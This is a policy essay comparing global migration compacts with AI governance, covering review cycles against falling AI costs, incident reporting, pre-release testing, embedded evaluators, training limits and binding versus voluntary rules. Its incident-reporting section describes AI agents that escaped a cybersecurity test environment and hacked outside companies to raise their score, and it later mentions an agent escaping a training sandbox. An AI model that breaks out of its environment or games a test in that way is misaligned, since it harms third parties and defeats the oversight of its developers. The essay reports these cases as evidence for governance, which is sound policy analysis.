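Governments agreed to write the migration compact in September 2016, and its first global review took place five years and eight months later, in May 2022. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that rate held for a four-year review cycle, the cost would fall about 28,600-fold (13 × 13 × 13 × 13). The table applies the same rate to shorter cycles.

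| Time between reviews | Instrument with this interval | Fall in cost | Later cost of a task that cost $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | The two global compacts | 28,600-fold | $35 |
| 2 years | Nuclear Security Summits | 169-fold | $5,900 |
| 1 year | AI summits in Paris and India | 13-fold | $77,000 |
| 4 months | The Financial Action Task Force's list | 2.4-fold | $425,000 |
| 3 months | Anthropic's risk reports, at their most frequent | 1.9-fold | $527,000 |

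This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody knows whether the rate will last and it differs greatly between tasks. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, while a rate of 13-fold a year would give about 47-fold over 18 months. The 13-fold figure also measures only the cost of repeating what the best models could already do, not how fast the best models improve or how dangerous they are.

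Still, falling costs change who a rule needs to cover. Suppose governments agree on safeguards for a capability that only five companies can afford. By the next review four years later, a student might be able to afford it, and those companies' pledges would cover a tiny part of the problem.

At Epoch AI's rate, governments would have to meet about every 11 months to hold a review each time costs fell tenfold, and every 14 weeks to hold one each time costs halved. Negotiating the 2026 migration declaration took ambassadors about six weeks, after months of regional reviews, so a new text every 14 weeks is hardly realistic. Governments could instead agree on a principle that rarely needs updating and let a technical body revise the numbers. They could also tie a review to an event, such as the completion of a much stronger model, so that it happens when there is something new to judge.

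More frequent meetings don't help if checking takes too long. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, proposes that developers publish how long it takes to build a system alongside how long it takes to check it. If build times keep shrinking and checking times don't, reviewers will fall behind however often they meet.

### Sharing incident reports

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. The agents were trying to get a higher score on the test and hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (2026), Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury use the case to argue for stronger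 safeguards and note that METR investigated it independently.

Other developers could use such a report to check their own test environments for the same weakness. Much of the benefit went to OpenAI's rivals, while OpenAI took much of the embarrassment, so every company has some reason to prefer reading other companies' reports to filing its own. But filing does a company only modest harm, and a company that shares can expect to learn from others in return.

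This incident would have been hard to conceal, because the companies the agents broke into might have noticed and spoken up. But when an agent escapes one part of a developer's network and reaches another, it harms no outsider, and only staff will know. A compact would work worst for these incidents, which may also be the most useful to hear about because they happen before anyone outside is hurt.

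National or state law can fill part of that gap. California, New York and now Illinois have laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But the penalties are weak. If regulators noticed half of all unreported incidents, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would by itself deter a company from hiding an incident only if hiding it was worth less than $500,000 to the company. Fear of a scandal is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

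A compact is useful between countries because no state law can make a developer in China tell one in California what went wrong. Governments could agree on what counts as an incident, what a report should contain, how quickly to send it and how to protect trade secrets. This would require little of them, and a common reporting format would work for years. The United States and China have already taken steps towards an incident hotline, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

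A rise in incident reports after the agreement could mean more accidents or better reporting, just as better records can make a migration route look deadlier. The time between an incident and its report would be a better measure of whether the agreement worked, if someone starts recording it before the agreement takes effect.

### Testing models before release

Companies already have some reason to test a model before they sell it, since customers dislike products that fail. But they also lose money every week a finished model sits unused, and customers can't tell a thorough test from a hasty one. Outsiders see the release and whatever the developer publishes about its tests, but not the tests that staff dropped for lack of time.

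The harm from one careless release depends partly on how the developer distributes the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but if it lets anyone download the weights, copies will remain after it changes its mind. A rule that works only after release is then of little use.

Governments have more leverage over AI developers than they ever had over refugee policy, because a developer needs permission to sell in large markets and cannot easily move away from all of them. The United States has shown how much this leverage can strengthen a non-binding text. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw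 its two most advanced models, which customers could not use again until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

On the five questions, this arrangement does better than either global compact. A developer that refuses to cooperate risks losing its market, and the government can act within days. Like the Financial Action Task Force's list, the text is non-binding but works because refusing has consequences that the text itself does not impose. A study that treated the framework as an ordinary voluntary commitment would therefore draw the wrong conclusion, because if every developer hands over its models, that will mainly show that companies take export controls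 seriously.

But the administration's AI testing framework is less open than the task force, which publishes its standards, the reasons for each listing and what a country has to do to get off the list. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration would not release information about it. Without published criteria, a company can't know in advance what would count as safe enough, and the public can't tell a decision about safety from a political favour or a grudge. A licensing law would normally settle who decides, on what grounds and how to appeal. The framework also depends on one administration's willingness to use its powers, and a later one could stop using them without repealing anything.

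A compact can still contribute shared testing methods. If governments accepted one another's test results, a developer could avoid repeating similar tests in a dozen countries, and smaller states without their own experts could rely on those results. But a government that might need to delay a model's release should have the legal power to do so before the model is ready.

### Evaluators inside the companies

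Two developers have tried to make their conduct more visible by giving outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

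Placing outside evaluators inside an AI company goes further than anything in the compacts. No government has let outside monitors sit in its migration ministry and read officials' internal messages. An evaluator inside the company might notice that staff ran fewer tests than usual, or that a model's safety report leaves out an awkward result.

Anthropic likens the METR staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their access, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas the evaluators are there by invitation. Under McKee's definition, people have control only if they can detect serious problems, challenge a decision, stop the system and undo what it did, and if they would face consequences for failing to act. The evaluators are well placed to detect problems and can challenge a decision, at least in print. They cannot stop a release,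 and OpenAI's right to request delays could matter a great deal if a warning is urgent.

Both arrangements are too new to judge by results. A reasonable test would be whether the evaluators publish something the company would clearly have preferred to keep quiet and still have the same access a year later. If Congress made such access compulsory, as Amodei proposes, a company could not end it after a bad report.

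### Limits on training much stronger models

In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. They present the limits as a way to keep people in charge while AI development continues. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

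Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal lacks a first limit, someone to check that labs respect it, and a consequence for a lab that does not. A refugee pledge with no number, date or penalty has much the same defects. Downes (2026), in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of setting no limits at all. This reading is a little harsh, because the first threshold is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is at least the start of a criterion, but nobody could be caught breaking the proposal as it stands.

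Whether such an agreement could hold without penalties depends on what the labs want. Axios describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab would most like to race while the others slow down. Each lab then does better by racing, whatever the others do, so an unenforced promise will fail. Altman and Brockman, however, write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. If every lab meant this, each would rather all slow down than race ahead alone, and would race only if it feared that others were racing. Labs in this situation, which game theorists call an assurance problem, could keep an agreement without penalties as long as each could see that the others were keeping it.

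The record is consistent with labs being either frightened or greedy. Companies that dropped their promises to pause cited competitors, which would be a frightened lab's real reason but could also be a greedy lab's excuse. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, "at a real competitive cost". This suggests that at least one lab will sometimes slow down alone for a while, but it doesn't show that the lab would do so for a year with a rival close behind.

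Even if every lab were sincere, it would be hard for all of them to keep to such a limit. If six labs each independently had a 90 per cent chance of respecting it, the chance that all six would do so would be only 53 per cent.

Labs would also need a way to measure what they are limiting. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki had proposed it as a shared metric a week earlier. Perplexity is attractive because anyone with access to a model can calculate it on the same texts and get a single number.

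Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's scores on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but he objected to using perplexity as the measure. Kaplan argues that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for completing tasks. A model trained this way can get better at hacking or research without getting better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. A lab could therefore respect the limit while its models became more dangerous. The official indicators for the refugee compact have a similar flaw, since their measure of fairness improved when a war drove refugees into rich countries.

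Inspectors would need tests that they change often, and access to models still in training. Counting computing power would not be enough. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent progress. Most Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates have usually been too high. An inspector who knew only how many chips a company owned could therefore misjudge its models badly.

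Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to legislate instead. The November essay proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At Epoch AI's rate, costs would fall by between a third and a half during that wait, much less than over any of the multi-year cycles. The wait would begin whenever a company had a new model, so it would not depend on convening a summit.

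But an American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei therefore combines such a law with export controls and safety talks between the two governments. A government considering a limit on training would have to consider whether it could verify the other side's conduct. So far, neither government has offered the other the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic.

### Where the comparison with migration breaks down

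Almost every country receives or sends migrants, whereas a small number of companies, mostly in two countries, build frontier AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Negotiators who need only a few signatures can ask for more precise promises. This advantage will shrink as any given capability gets cheaper and more companies can build it, so an agreement among today's leaders needs a way to bring in later arrivals.

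Partial compliance also achieves less in limiting AI training than in resettling refugees. If states deliver half of the resettlement places they promised, half of those refugees still get a new home, and one state's refusal doesn't undo another's contribution. But if half of the leading labs slow down, the others may take their customers and reach the dangerous capability a few months later. The nuclear summits succeeded with roughly three-quarters of promises kept, but the same rate for a limit on training might achieve almost nothing.

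A lab also cannot always make up for a late start. A government that resettles nobody this year can admit twice as many people next year, though those who waited will have suffered. But nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or be sure of regaining control over a system that has learned to evade it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments can learn from a review what went wrong, but for some failures they would learn it too late to help.

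In other respects AI is easier to govern than migration. Regulators can fine a company, and its staff may side with the public. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes an appeal from employees, including senior executives, for government help with tools to slow development. Recruitment gives companies another reason to behave well. Amodei asks new staff who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in making this claim, but the effect is a plausible reason why voluntary standards might spread faster between labs than between interior ministries.

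Evidence is also better for AI safeguards than for migration policy. Researchers can put the same questions to two versions of a model, one with a safeguard and one without, and repeat the test a thousand times, whereas nobody can rerun Germany's migration policy without the compact. Researchers may therefore be able to find out within months whether a particular safeguard works, but it is still as hard as ever to establish whether a promise led the company to adopt it.

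### Soft law first, binding law, or neither

People who favour starting with non-binding agreements argue that these can be reached quickly and include many countries. The clearest current example is Britain, whose prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the British presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts can check them, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the wrong hands.

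McKee provides some historical evidence for starting small. Nearly all of the fifty older mechanisms in the study began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. The sample probably makes this method look more effective than it is, because histories seldom mention a rule that one party adopted and everyone else ignored. But California's law also followed a policy that one company had adopted alone. McKee proposes that AI developers start in a similar way, with one lab publishing information about its own controls, and that contracts, an independent body and laws follow.

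The timetable is tight. Burnham proposed the deal in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). An agreement at the end of 2027 would take 15 months, whereas the migration compact took 27 months from first commitment to endorsement. In those 15 months, costs would fall about 25-fold at Epoch AI's rate. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. A text that satisfied the United States, China and the companies might well be too vague for any state to break.

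Supporters of binding law reply that companies have already weakened their promises under competitive pressure, and that only a rule that binds every company removes that pressure. Some want a treaty to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, because they do not expect developers to solve alignment in time. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, although Anthropic called in June for a mechanism that would make a coordinated global pause possible. The two positions are compatible, because governments can set up such a mechanism without intending to use it yet.

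Law can be slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. It also matters who drafts the law. Under a confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a separate Senate draft would create a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. If Congress replaced the states' reporting rules with weaker ones, a binding law would leave the public less informed.

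Sceptics of both approaches doubt that companies or governments will restrain themselves when the stakes are high. Some suspect the motives of the companies asking for rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a firm shapes regulation to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford audits that would ruin a small one. It is a good reason to exempt small developers and to have someone other than Anthropic write the bill, but a weaker reason to have no rules, since the same companies would then set their own.

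The answers to the five questions support different approaches for different risks. Governments can start exchanging incident reports under a non-binding text now, and lose little if it works poorly. Waiting for a compact before legislating on release tests and training limits leaves governments without legal powers in the meantime. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. If the G20 talks produce only general principles, Britain will have spent a year or more without powers it could have given itself. The White House, by contrast, is considering giving legal force to the voluntary promises in its own accord, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).
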